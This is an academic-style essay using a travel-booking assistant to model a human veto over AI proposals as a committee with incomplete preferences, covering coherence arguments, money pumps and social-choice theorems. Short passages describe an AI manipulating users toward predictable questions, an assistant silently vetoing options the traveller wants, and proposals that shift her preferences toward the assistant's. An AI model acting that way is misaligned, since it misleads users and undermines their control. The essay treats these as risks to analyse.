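# A human veto over an AI's proposals, modelled as a committee with incomplete preferences

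## What does it take for something to count as one coherent agent?

When a human has a veto over an AI's proposals, the AI suggests actions and only those the person accepts take effect. If the person refuses a proposal or the AI suggests nothing, the status quo continues. Theory about such arrangements comes mostly from decision theory, which studies what it means to choose consistently, and from work on group decisions.

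The running example is a travel assistant that proposes bookings to one traveller, with four possible outcomes. The numbers below are each party's utilities, which are higher for outcomes that party prefers.

| Option | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| O: no trip | 0 | 0 |
| A: the coast, standard room | 2 | 1 |
| A+: the coast, better room | 3 | 2 |
| B: the city | 1 | 3 |

The AI's column represents what its training has led it to favour. "The pair" means the human who holds the veto and the AI that makes the proposals.

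### An adviser and someone who takes the advice

Many people regard an AI that only answers or recommends as safer than one that acts. The forum post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, signed only "Steve", gives the usual names: an oracle answers questions and does nothing else, while an agent might also send emails or control machinery. The post's case for oracles is partly about enforcement. A rule that an AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it. (In 2022 the author added that the post has errors and no longer reflects the author's thinking.)

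A system that only gives advice can still form part of an agent if people act on that advice. Arbital's online reference entry *Advanced nonagent* breaks a standard agent into five steps: it observes the world, builds a model, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses among them by their consequences, and carries out the choice. An oracle that produces plans leaves the fifth step to people. If a traveller books whatever an AI assistant recommends, all five steps still happen, split between the assistant and the traveller. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that the same can happen with the system it proposes, a predictor meant to have no goals of its own. If someone asks the predictor what to do to reach a goal and keeps feeding it the observations that follow from each action, the non-agentic AI becomes an agent.

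A separate worry is that the AI is already an agent by itself. Arbital points out that if a text channel is the only restriction, then text is how the AI acts, and the humans are part of the environment it optimizes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) takes the same view of a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world. It notes that even the modest aim of minimizing future prediction error gives the model an incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

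Careful design might remove this second worry. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a training process that never uses the effects of releasing a prediction as a reward. They prove, under stated assumptions, that this training is unlikely to yield a dangerous predictor. But the guarantee covers only the predictor. Any agency the system needs comes from ordinary code wrapped around it, and the paper states that its result does not rule out use inside an agentic system. A person who acts on the predictions can fill the same role as that code. So even if the predictor is perfectly disinterested, it remains an open question whether the predictor and the person together count as one coherent agent.

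One approach is to list what agents can do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, name seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. They add that an organized group of agents can also be capable of agency in its own right. The pair does reasonably well on this list, since the assistant represents the environment and plans, the traveller decides, and either may learn. We can use the list to judge that the pair is somewhat agent-like, but not to predict which holiday gets booked.

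### Coherence as a test

Coherence is attractive because it makes an agent's choices predictable. If an agent's preferences are consistent, an observer who knows its goals and beliefs can work out its choices, including ones nobody has yet seen it make. For example, someone who knows that the traveller ranks A+ above A, A above B and B above O can say what she will pick from any set of these options.

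This kind of prediction works fairly well on current language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility rankings to pairwise choices by seven models in four subject areas, then used each ranking to predict held-out choices. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, with a low of 88.9%. As the paper's title suggests, a ranking that predicts a model's answers to pairwise questions does not necessarily predict what the model will work for.

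AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because one can always write down a function that rates that exact history above all others. The test has to exclude such functions, since coherence helps with prediction only when the ranking is over outcomes an observer can name beforehand, such as the coast and the city.

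### The four axioms

The standard account of consistent preference comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The account rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first, or both.
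- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

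An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function *u*, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery *L* that gives outcome *xᵢ* with probability *pᵢ*, this is

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i).$$

An agent of this kind is an expected utility maximizer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses the axioms to evaluate language models.

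The formula gives the numbers in the travel table their meaning. Suppose the traveller can have A for certain, or a gamble that yields A+ with probability *p* and no trip otherwise. A is worth 2 to her and the gamble 3*p*, so she takes the gamble only if *p* is above two thirds. For the assistant, A is worth 1 and the gamble 2*p*, so it favours the gamble when *p* is above one half. Utilities represent only dispositions like these. Doubling every number in one column, or adding ten to each, would leave that party's choices unchanged. The two columns therefore have no common unit, and the assistant's 3 for the city does not mean that it wants the city more than the traveller wants the coast.

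### Completeness, indifference and gaps

Completeness seems the most innocuous of the four conditions. An agent faced with two options has to do something, and its behaviour appears to reveal its preference. If it reliably takes one of them, it appears to prefer that option, and if it wavers, it appears to be indifferent.

The last inference fails because an agent can lack a preference between X and Y in two ways. It is indifferent between them if it finds each at least as good as the other. It has a preferential gap between them if it finds neither at least as good as the other. Completeness allows indifference but forbids gaps, so preferences with gaps are incomplete.

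Indifference and a preference gap can look identical in a single choice, since an agent might toss a coin in either case. A small improvement to one option, which philosophers call a sweetening, can tell them apart. If two pots hold ten dollars each, someone indifferent between them will prefer whichever pot receives an eleventh dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still have none after a dollar is added to the egg, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. This pattern indicates a gap. The travel options allow the same test, since A+ is A with a room upgrade as the sweetening. Someone torn between the coast and the city in the same way would still be torn after the upgrade.

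The distinction between a preference gap and indifference matters only if the two lead to different behaviour. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes this point in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). If every indifference in a complete set of preferences is replaced with a gap and nothing else changes, the resulting preferences are no easier to exploit than before. He therefore makes insensitivity to small changes part of his definition of a gap.

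*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave 23 language models forced choices and found that larger models were more decisive, which it took as a sign of emerging completeness. In the largest models, the probability of cyclic preferences also fell below 1%. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and likewise found that coherence rose with capability. The findings on cycles bear directly on transitivity. Decisiveness is weaker evidence of completeness, because a forced choice gives a model no way to show that it can't rank two options, and an agent with complete preferences may be indifferent between many options. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then prefers it.

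Language models can also fail to recognise gaps in other people's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a description of someone's preferences and asked them to compare bundles that the description left unranked. In one set of trials, the two models almost never answered correctly that the description didn't settle the comparison, even though they got every matched comparison right when it did. Rewriting the description in natural language did not help.

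### Money pumps and dominated strategies

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that violating them costs money. Gustafsson opens with a job candidate in 1955 whose preferences are cyclic. She has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. For the prestige, she prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the difference in pay between those two is large enough to outweigh the prestige.

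The dean charges her $20 per swap. She pays to exchange the full professorship for the assistant post, pays again to move to the associate post, and pays a third time to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again. A money pump is a series of trades like this, which leaves an agent with something it ranks below what it could have kept. She followed a dominated strategy, because another available strategy, keeping the first contract, had a result she ranks higher.

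A candidate who knew the dean's plan could look ahead and escape. After the first swap she would see that further trading leads back to the full professorship minus more fees, which she likes less than the assistant post she now holds. She would stop there, having paid $20 for something she wanted. Gustafsson accepts this and rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. In terms of the dean's story, the payment comes first:

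1. The dean offers to end the matter at once: pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. If she declines, he offers the associate post in exchange for the full professorship.
3. If she declines that too, he offers the assistant post in exchange for the full professorship.

She reasons backwards. At the third offer she would accept, because she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. So at the second offer she would really be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post. She prefers the first, so she pays. Yet she could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. The argument assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept free, and that her choice at each point depends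 only on what still lies ahead.

### The coherence argument

Writers on AI safety have drawn a conclusion about machines from examples like these. In its standard form the argument has two premises:

1. An agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximizer will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.

The conclusion of the argument is that sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as expected utility maximizers. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the core of the first premise, that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent overall preference ordering must be using dominated strategies.

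The fullest popular defence is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. He argues from particular failures. Someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings can pay a penny while switching between them and end up with the topping they started with. A hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget must spend as if each life had the same price, except when an option is too large for the budget. Otherwise, the administrator could save more people by reallocating the same money.

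For independence, he uses the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that cancels the gamble half the time. Suppose a switch determines which gamble a person with these preferences will face, and it starts at "$1 million". Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to "$5 million". If the toss lets the gamble go ahead, she pays another penny to move it back.

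Yudkowsky does not expect any real system to be perfectly coherent, because perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He claims only that if an AI is powerful enough that humans cannot catch it defeating its own purposes, it will look to them like something with consistent preferences. He also says in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

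The disputed step is completeness. The dean could charge for each swap because the candidate strictly preferred the next contract to the one she held. Someone with a preferential gap between two contracts has no strict preference between them, so the dean couldn't charge her for that swap, and critics deny that avoiding dominated strategies would force her to fill the gap. Gustafsson argues that rationality does require completeness. The dispute matters because an agent with even one gap is not an expected utility maximizer, however orderly its other preferences are. It is natural to look for gaps in the pair's preferences, because the traveller ranks the coast above the city, the assistant ranks the city above the coast, and nothing happens unless both agree.

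## How does a human veto make the pair a committee with incomplete preferences?

The model starts from a status quo, which in the traveller's case is O (no trip). Any proposal she accepts becomes the new status quo, and the assistant's next proposal is a change from it.

Every change needs the consent of both the assistant, which consents by proposing it, and the traveller, who consents by accepting it. Suppose the traveller has the city booked and would rather go to the coast. If the assistant never proposes the coast, she stays with the city, just as if it had voted against the swap. So the assistant can also veto a change, by not proposing it, even if its designers never meant to give it a veto. This makes the pair a committee of two members, each with a utility function, who change the status quo only by unanimous consent.

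The simplest assumption is that the members follow the myopic veto rule, under which each member refuses any single step that leaves them worse off than the status quo, without looking further ahead. A traveller who follows this rule accepts the city from O, because 1 is more than 0, even if a better offer might come later. An assistant that follows it never proposes a step that lowers its own utility.

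### The shared preference

The pair's shared preference is the ranking on which both members agree. If *u*<sub>H</sub> is the human's utility function and *u*<sub>AI</sub> the AI's, the pair finds *x* at least as good as *y* exactly when both members do:

$$x \succsim y \iff u_H(x) \ge u_H(y) \ \text{ and } \ u_{AI}(x) \ge u_{AI}(y).$$

The pair prefers *x* to *y* if neither member loses by having *x* instead and at least one gains. If one would gain and the other would lose, neither option is at least as good as the other, and the pair has a preferential gap. The four travel options make six pairs:

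| Comparison | Human | AI | Shared preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and O | 2 > 0 | 1 > 0 | A above O |
| A+ and O | 3 > 0 | 2 > 0 | A+ above O |
| B and O | 1 > 0 | 3 > 0 | B above O |
| A+ and A | 3 > 2 | 2 > 1 | A+ above A |
| B and A | 1 < 2 | 3 > 1 | gap |
| B and A+ | 1 < 3 | 3 > 2 | gap |

Each member has complete preferences, and the gaps appear only when the two columns are combined. These gaps are real by the sweetening test, because both members prefer A with the room upgrade to A without it, but the pair still doesn't rank the upgraded A against B.

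No single utility function can reproduce this. A utility function assigns a number to each option, so it can represent "no preference" only as a tie. B would need the same number as both A and A+. Then A and A+ would have equal numbers, but the pair prefers A+.

A function could still respect the existing preferences and fill in the rest arbitrarily. Ignoring ties, it could rank B below A, between A and A+, or above A+. Each ranking wrongly predicts at least one swap. For instance, if B is below A, the pair should exchange the city for the coast, but the assistant blocks that.

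### The order of the offers

Suppose the assistant proposes the city first. Both members gain compared with no trip, so the traveller accepts and the pair holds B. Moving from B to A or A+ would lower the assistant's utility, so it proposes neither, and the pair stays at B.

Now suppose the assistant proposes the standard room at the coast first. Both members gain again, and the pair holds A. If the assistant then proposes the better room, both gain once more and the pair reaches A+. If it later proposes the city, the proposal fails because the traveller's utility would drop from 3 to 1. The members, their utilities and the options are the same in both cases, but the pair ends up with a different holiday because the order of proposals changed. This path dependence gives the assistant influence over the outcome, because it sets the order.

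Path dependence also makes the pair's choices easy to misread. Suppose a hotel offers to swap one booking for another, and both members must agree. The pair refuses A+ when it holds B and refuses B when it holds A+. Someone who took every refusal as a preference would conclude that the pair prefers each booking to the other. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler warns against this inference for individual people. Someone who can't compare two options may keep the one she has without thinking it better, so her choices need not reveal her preferences.

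### Wentworth's committee argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a general argument for modelling systems like this as committees in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines an agent that prefers any topping to a plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. If it has just one of the two toppings, it won't switch to the other, whereas an indifferent agent would switch back and forth as long as switching was free.

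A committee of two behaves this way. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni, and each approves any change that doesn't lower their own utility. They approve adding either topping, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. They reject swapping one topping for the other in either direction, because one member would lose, so the committee has no preference between the two toppings. Wentworth also argues that the committee doesn't throw away resources, but assessing that claim requires a closer look at what the committee passes up.

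He also claims the converse, that a committee requiring unanimity can represent any consistent preferences. By "consistent" he means that no chain of preferences leads back to where it started, as the job candidate's did. If he is right, a set of utility functions joined by vetoes is enough to avoid circular trades, and a single utility function is not required.

The argument extends to preferences that depend on history. Wentworth's example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. This looks inconsistent if "New York" is one state. He splits it into "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", which removes the inconsistency. The traveller cannot move directly between the two new states, so she has no preference between them, and her preferences are incomplete. The variable that distinguishes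 such states is a hidden state. In a financial market, he argues, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among traders. Two markets with identical prices can respond differently to the same offer because different people hold the money. A market accepts an outside trade if it can be divided so that no trader is worse off.

For the travel pair, the current booking can play this role. An observer who sees the proposals but not the booking will see the pair sometimes accept the city and sometimes refuse it. Once the observer records the booking as part of the state, the pair's choices are consistent.

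### How many members a ranking needs

Two members cannot produce every possible pattern of gaps. Wentworth uses a mathematical quantity called order dimension to find how many members a given pattern needs. Each member has an axis, and the options are placed so that one ranks at least as high as another exactly when it is at least as high on every axis. The order dimension is the smallest number of axes for which this is possible. For the travel options it is two, because a single axis would rank B against A, which the pair leaves unranked, while the two columns of the utility table work as axes.

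With a third possible pizza topping, the committee needs three members. Suppose the agent always welcomes an extra topping and has no other preferences. It then has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushrooms with olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. By the same reasoning, some member ranks mushrooms alone above pepperoni with olives, and some member ranks olives alone above pepperoni with mushrooms. If there are only two members, one of them must hold two of these views, say the first two. That member ranks pepperoni alone above mushrooms with olives, which it likes at least as much as mushrooms alone. It also ranks mushrooms alone above pepperoni with olives, which it likes at least as much as pepperoni alone. It therefore ranks pepperoni alone above pepperoni alone, which is impossible.

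This means that observation could refute the model. If the pair's choices showed the three-topping pattern, the pair could not consist of two members who each have one fixed utility function.

Wentworth notes that the committee needs only finitely many members if the list of options is finite, but may need infinitely many if the list is infinite. Candeal's *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* characterizes when finitely many members are enough.

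### Several utility functions instead of one

Economists studied this structure long before it came up in discussions of AI. They call a set of utility functions a multi-utility representation of a preference if one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first option at least as high a number as the second. The two columns of the travel table are such a set.

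*Partial representations of orderings* (2024) cites a proof by Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that every preorder has such a representation. A preorder is a ranking that is transitive and counts each option as at least as good as itself, but it may leave some pairs of options unranked. One way to see why every preorder has a representation is to take, for each option *z*, the function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as *z* and 0 to the rest. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then by transitivity *x* scores 1 on every function where *y* does. If *x* is not at least as good as *y*, then *x* scores 0 on the function for *y*, where *y* scores 1.

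For the travel options, this recipe produces a committee of three members, none of whom resembles the traveller or the assistant. One cares only whether the trip is to the coast, another only whether it includes the better room, and the third only whether it is to the city. (The function for O gives 1 to everything and can be dropped.) Together they generate exactly the six comparisons in the table above. A committee of two would generate the same comparisons if one member ranked only the coastal options and the other wanted only the city. So the committee's members cannot be identified from its shared preference over definite trips.

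The game theorist Robert Aumann began the systematic study of incomplete preferences over gambles in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's but dropped completeness, which he considered "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He looked for a single function that agrees with every preference the agent has. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that such a function does not fully describe incomplete preferences, because it also ranks the pairs that the agent leaves unranked.

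Later work therefore used sets of functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the central theorem in 2004. It concerns a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any two lotteries *p* and *q*,

$$p \succsim q \iff EU_u(p) \ge EU_u(q) \ \text{ for every } u \in U,$$

where the subscript indicates which utility function the expectation uses. When there are finitely many outcomes, as in the travel example, such a set exists if and only if the preference is a preorder that satisfies independence and a continuity condition. These are the standard axioms without completeness. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, extended the result to countably many outcomes and showed that it can fail beyond that, and McCarthy and colleagues likewise found that continuity in its usual form is not enough in the uncountable case.

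The theorem also says when two sets of utility functions represent the same preference over lotteries. They do so only if they generate the same functions by taking weighted sums with non-negative weights, adding constants and taking limits. So if there are exactly two members and they don't share a ranking, the preference fixes each member's utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. For example, the pair agrees with a committee of a coast-lover and a city-lover about every definite trip, but the two committees disagree about whether the standard room at the coast is better than a 30% chance of the city and otherwise no trip. The traveller gets 2 from the coast and 0.3 from the gamble, and the assistant gets 1 and 0.9, so the pair prefers the coast. In the other committee, the city-lover objects because the coast is worth nothing to it.

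All this takes the probabilities as given. McCarthy and colleagues mention that incomplete preferences can reflect incomplete beliefs as well as incomplete tastes, and the same is true of a committee. If the traveller and the assistant both want sunshine but disagree about the chance of rain at the coast, they may block each other's choices even though their utilities are identical.

### One dictator or two vetoes

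One might hope that a cleverer rule for combining the two rankings would avoid the gaps. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a group ranking, limits what such a rule can do. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which applies to a finite group choosing among at least three options. Arrow required the rule to satisfy these conditions:

- Unlimited domain: the rule gives an answer whatever the members' rankings are.
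- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.

If the group's ranking must also be complete and transitive, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group strictly prefers whatever one particular member strictly prefers.

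Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, dropped Arrow's requirement that the group's preferences be complete and kept his other conditions. He proved that a unique set of members, which he calls an oligarchy, then decides any question on which they all have the same strict preference. If two of them have opposite strict preferences, the group leaves the options unranked. Weymark does not spell out the two-person case, but it follows from his theorem. The oligarchy is either the human or the AI alone, who then dictates, or both of them, in which case each has a veto.

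The travel options can show how his proof works. Both members rank A+ above A, so by weak Pareto the group must too. If a rule also placed B at least as high as A+, then by transitivity it would have to place B above A, and the assistant would have prevailed alone against the traveller, who prefers A. Under Arrow's conditions, anyone who can do this for one pair of options can do it for every pair, so the assistant would be a dictator. If the rule instead places A+ at least as high as B, the same argument in reverse makes the traveller a dictator. The reversed argument uses an imagined case in which the assistant ranks O between B and A+. Unlimited domain allows such a case, and by independence the change can't affect how the group ranks B and A+. So if neither member is a dictator, the group cannot rank B against A+ at all.

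Weymark's result leaves only the rule defined above for the shared preference if we add two assumptions. The first is that the rule treats members symmetrically. The second is a stronger Pareto condition: the group finds one option at least as good as another if every member does, and strictly better if at least one member also strictly prefers it. Weymark also describes a trade-off between sharing authority and being able to rank options. For example, if a second traveller joined the booking with her own veto, the shared preference could lose comparisons but not gain any.

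*Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard wrote in 1969 (Gibbard 2014), keeps completeness and gives up the transitivity of indifference instead. Gibbard too ended with an oligarchy, which he named after the *liberum veto*, the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block a decision. In his version disagreement counts as indifference, so the pair would be indifferent between B and A and between B and A+, yet prefer A+ to A. Weymark shows that when no member is indifferent between any options, the two versions leave the same options unbeaten, here A+ and B.

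None of this proves that a human and an AI must work by mutual veto, because a designer can give up one of Arrow's conditions. For example, adding the two utilities gives a complete ranking, with A+ at 5, B at 4 and A at 3. But the utilities have no common unit, so this order is arbitrary. Tripling the assistant's numbers moves B to the top, with 10 against 9 for A+. Gibbard himself came to doubt another part of the framework, and *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014) argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines the reason for expecting a group's choices to follow the same ranking whatever options are available.

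### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the assistant wants what it proposes and stays silent only about changes it does not want. Many assistants do not fit this assumption. One that lists every available trip, or books whatever the traveller asks for, has no effective veto, so the traveller can always get to A+, even from B, and the pair's preferences are hers. An assistant may also leave out an option because it never found it. This looks the same as a veto from outside, but a better search would find the option. The two-member model fits best when training has given the assistant preferences of its own and the traveller depends on it for her options.

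The model also assumes that refusal leaves things as they were. Suppose that the traveller's leave expires if she doesn't book today, and that she values a lost holiday at −2. She would then accept a trip worth −1, although she ranks it below O, where she started. The model still applies if we define the status quo as what will follow a refusal, but her consent no longer shows that the proposal improved on her earlier position. Bookings can also be hard to undo. If the hotel charges for changes, the move from A to A+ is a move to A+ minus a fee, which should have its own row in the table.

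The model also requires the traveller to have a single stable ranking. If she is herself torn between the coast and the city, representing her preferences takes at least two utility functions, so the modelled committee has three or more members. Her ranking may also change after a booking. If she comes to prefer the city once the coast is booked, the assistant can propose the city and she will accept a swap she would originally have refused. The case is harder if the assistant can change her ranking by how it describes a trip, because her utilities then depend partly on the assistant.

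Even where these assumptions hold, the shared preference does not determine what happens when the pair has neither A nor B. The pair prefers both to no trip (O) and has no preference between them. The advice to keep what you have does not help, because the pair has O. Some writers take this as an objection to incomplete preferences, since an agent must do something. For the pair, the procedure determines the outcome. If the assistant proposes one trip at a time, the outcome depends on which it proposes first, but if it has to show both together and let the traveller pick, she takes the coast. The model is therefore a poor guide to behaviour until someone specifies this procedure, and two products built around the same assistant could produce different holidays.

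### Gaps without a committee

This does not imply that an agent with gaps in its preferences must contain several smaller agents. Mandler attributes gaps in a single person's preferences to the lack of any common benefit by which she could compare two options. She may then change the status quo only when all her conflicting attitudes agree, so she behaves like a committee even though she is one person. According to Leonetti, the same utility functions might belong to different agents, or they might describe one person who is unsure of her future tastes. The odd committee of three also shows that a formal construction can easily supply "members".

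For the pair, the argument runs in the safer direction, from the members to the gaps in their joint preferences. It starts with the traveller and the assistant, and their disagreement and the veto rule create the gaps. The direction matters when a conclusion depends on what the members might do. The traveller and the assistant could agree that she accepts the city this year in return for the coast next year, but three yes-or-no functions that represent the same preferences cannot bargain.

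## Can the pair be money-pumped, and what does it pass up?

The dean could charge the job candidate repeatedly because the candidate's preferences ran in a circle. To exploit the travel pair in the same way, someone would need a series of swaps that the traveller and the assistant both accept, and that leaves them with their original booking minus the fees they paid. No such series exists as long as both members follow the myopic veto rule and their utilities stay fixed. But the same rule makes the pair miss some improvements that both members want.

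### Why accepted swaps never form a circle

The proof adds the two utilities together. Let

$$S(x) = u_H(x) + u_{AI}(x),$$

and suppose the pair moves from *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>1</sub> and so on up to *x*<sub>n</sub>. If each step leaves neither member worse off and at least one better off, then

$$S(x_0) < S(x_1) < \dots < S(x_n).$$

The pair therefore never returns to a booking it has left. It also cannot end up with its first booking minus a fee. Neither member prefers that to the original booking, so its sum is at most *S*(*x*<sub>0</sub>), but every booking the pair switches to has a higher sum than *S*(*x*<sub>0</sub>).

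The proof works even if the two utilities have no common unit, because the sum would still rise at every step if we tripled the assistant's numbers. Starting from O, the pair can make at most two swaps, to A and then to A+.

Strictly, the myopic veto rule also allows swaps that leave both members exactly as well off as before. *S* then doesn't change, so the pair could cycle through equally good bookings. It still couldn't lose money that way, because any member who had to pay a fee for such a swap would be worse off and would refuse.

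*S* rises whenever the pair moves, but the pair doesn't maximize it. The pair refuses to swap A for B, which would raise *S* from 3 to 4, and refuses to swap B for A+, which would raise it from 4 to 5. *Why Subagents?* calls a function like this a "weak" utility function. An observer can use it to rule out trading in circles, but not to predict which swaps the pair will accept.

This argument needs little change when outcomes are uncertain. Wentworth left open whether every unexploitable system can be represented as a committee under uncertainty, but here we need only the easier converse, that a committee can't be money-pumped. If a member updates its beliefs consistently, it expects news to leave its expected utility unchanged on average, and accepted swaps never lower it. By its own beliefs, each member can therefore expect to finish at least as well off as if the pair had refused every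 swap, though bad luck may still leave it worse off.

### The single-souring pump

An agent without circular preferences can still lose out if it chooses arbitrarily whenever it has a preferential gap. In a single-souring money pump, the agent starts with one option and ends with a slightly worse version of it. Suppose an agent with the pair's preferences holds A+. A travel company offers to exchange A+ for B and, if the agent accepts, offers to exchange B for A. If the agent tosses a coin at each gap, it will end up with A a quarter of the time, though it could have kept A+.

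The veto rule blocks this at both steps:

| Swap | Human | AI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ to B | 3 → 1 | 2 → 3 | the traveller refuses |
| B to A | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 | the assistant refuses |

The pump fails at the first offer. Even if the traveller accepted the city by mistake, the assistant would block the second swap.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which the agent's preferences compel it to accept a sure loss, from non-forcing ones, in which its preferences only permit the loss. An agent is unexploitable if it is immune to forcing pumps. The single-souring pump is non-forcing, because an agent with a gap between A+ and B may keep A+.

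In Proposition 1, which covers forcing pumps, Petersen proves that an agent facing no uncertainty is unexploitable, even if it never looks ahead, provided it is Suzumura consistent and chooses by strong maximality. Suzumura consistency means that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons leads from an option back to itself with a strict preference somewhere along the way. Strong maximality is a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent discards any option if it strictly prefers another available one, then discards any option it finds exactly as good as one already discarded. It may choose any option that remains.

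This result is about single agents, but it also applies to the pair's shared preference, which is transitive and therefore Suzumura consistent. It doesn't by itself stop the single-souring pump. When the pair holds A+ and can have B, neither option is worse by the shared preference, so strong maximality permits the swap. The veto rule settles such cases by keeping the current booking. Petersen instead prevents the single-souring pump with a rule that looks ahead.

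### Keeping what you have

The economist Michael Mandler gives the same advice to individuals. He argues that choosing arbitrarily between options they can't compare endangers goals they are clear about, such as having more money. The obvious protection is to stick with the status quo. In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) adds that an agent who gives up the status quo only for something unambiguously better can make intransitive choices without harm.

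The pair makes such choices. It keeps A when offered B, keeps B when offered A+, and swaps A for A+. If we read these choices as preferences, they form a circle like the job candidate's. But the first two are refusals, and a trader makes no money from a refusal. To exploit the circle, the trader would need the pair to swap A+ for B and then B for A, and it does neither. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* uses status quo maintenance in a similar way, to answer philosophers who claim that "better than" itself is not transitive.

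Psychologists and economists have often treated this reluctance to swap as a bias. One example is the endowment effect, in which people demand more for something they own than they would have paid to get it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) divides decisions into two stages, evaluating the options and then turning that evaluation into a choice. It attributes the endowment effect to caution in the second stage, and argues that this explains the effect better than the usual account, loss aversion in the first stage. If so, people who hold on to what they have may be handling incomplete preferences sensibly.

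Another explanation is that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this turns one person into several agents, one for each set of possessions, and leaves no way to judge whether her decisions benefit or harm her. If her preferences are instead fixed but incomplete, her refusals serve her interests and there is no reason to expect them to stop. Both explanations fit many of the same refusals, but the no-circle proof compares utilities across steps, so it works only if preferences are fixed.

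### When the guarantee fails

Suppose the assistant rates two coastal hotels, North and South, equally and doesn't care about the traveller's money. On Monday she holds South but prefers North, so she pays $20 to switch. On Tuesday her taste reverses and she pays $20 to switch back. She now has South again and $40 less. The assistant had no reason to object, since it lost nothing at either step. Both switches passed the veto rule, but the traveller's utility function changed between them, so no single sum of the pair's utilities rose at both steps.

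A member with fixed preferences gives the pair some protection against money pumps, because that member's utility still never falls. Suppose the traveller briefly comes to prefer the city, gives up A+ for B and then changes her mind back. She is stuck in the city, since the assistant won't propose leaving. She has dropped from 3 to 1 by her original ranking, but this is not a money pump by the pair's shared preference, because the assistant gained.

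The same circle can occur even when nobody changes their mind. If the traveller prefers North, her partner prefers South, and either of them can approve a change alone in the app, each may pay $20 to undo the other's choice. This could also happen in an office where reviewers on different shifts approve an AI's proposals by different standards. If both partners must approve every change, the proof works again, with a sum of three utilities.

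The guarantee concerns what a proposal actually brings, but the traveller can veto only on the basis of what she expects, so she may also accept a proposal that leaves her worse off. With each mistake she loses no more than the amount she misjudged, but small losses can add up. If she overlooks any loss smaller than 0.1, ten accepted proposals can leave her nearly a full unit worse off, roughly the difference between the better room and the standard one. This matters most when her mistakes all go in the same direction, for instance because each proposal moves the booking a little closer to what the assistant favours.

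Finally, refusal may not restore the status quo. Suppose the pair holds A+ and the hotel threatens to cancel the booking unless the traveller pays another $20. Refusal now leads to O, so she pays. The hotel can make the threat again next week. Each payment is better than refusing, but the pair gets steadily poorer because each threat lowers the position from which it judges the next offer.

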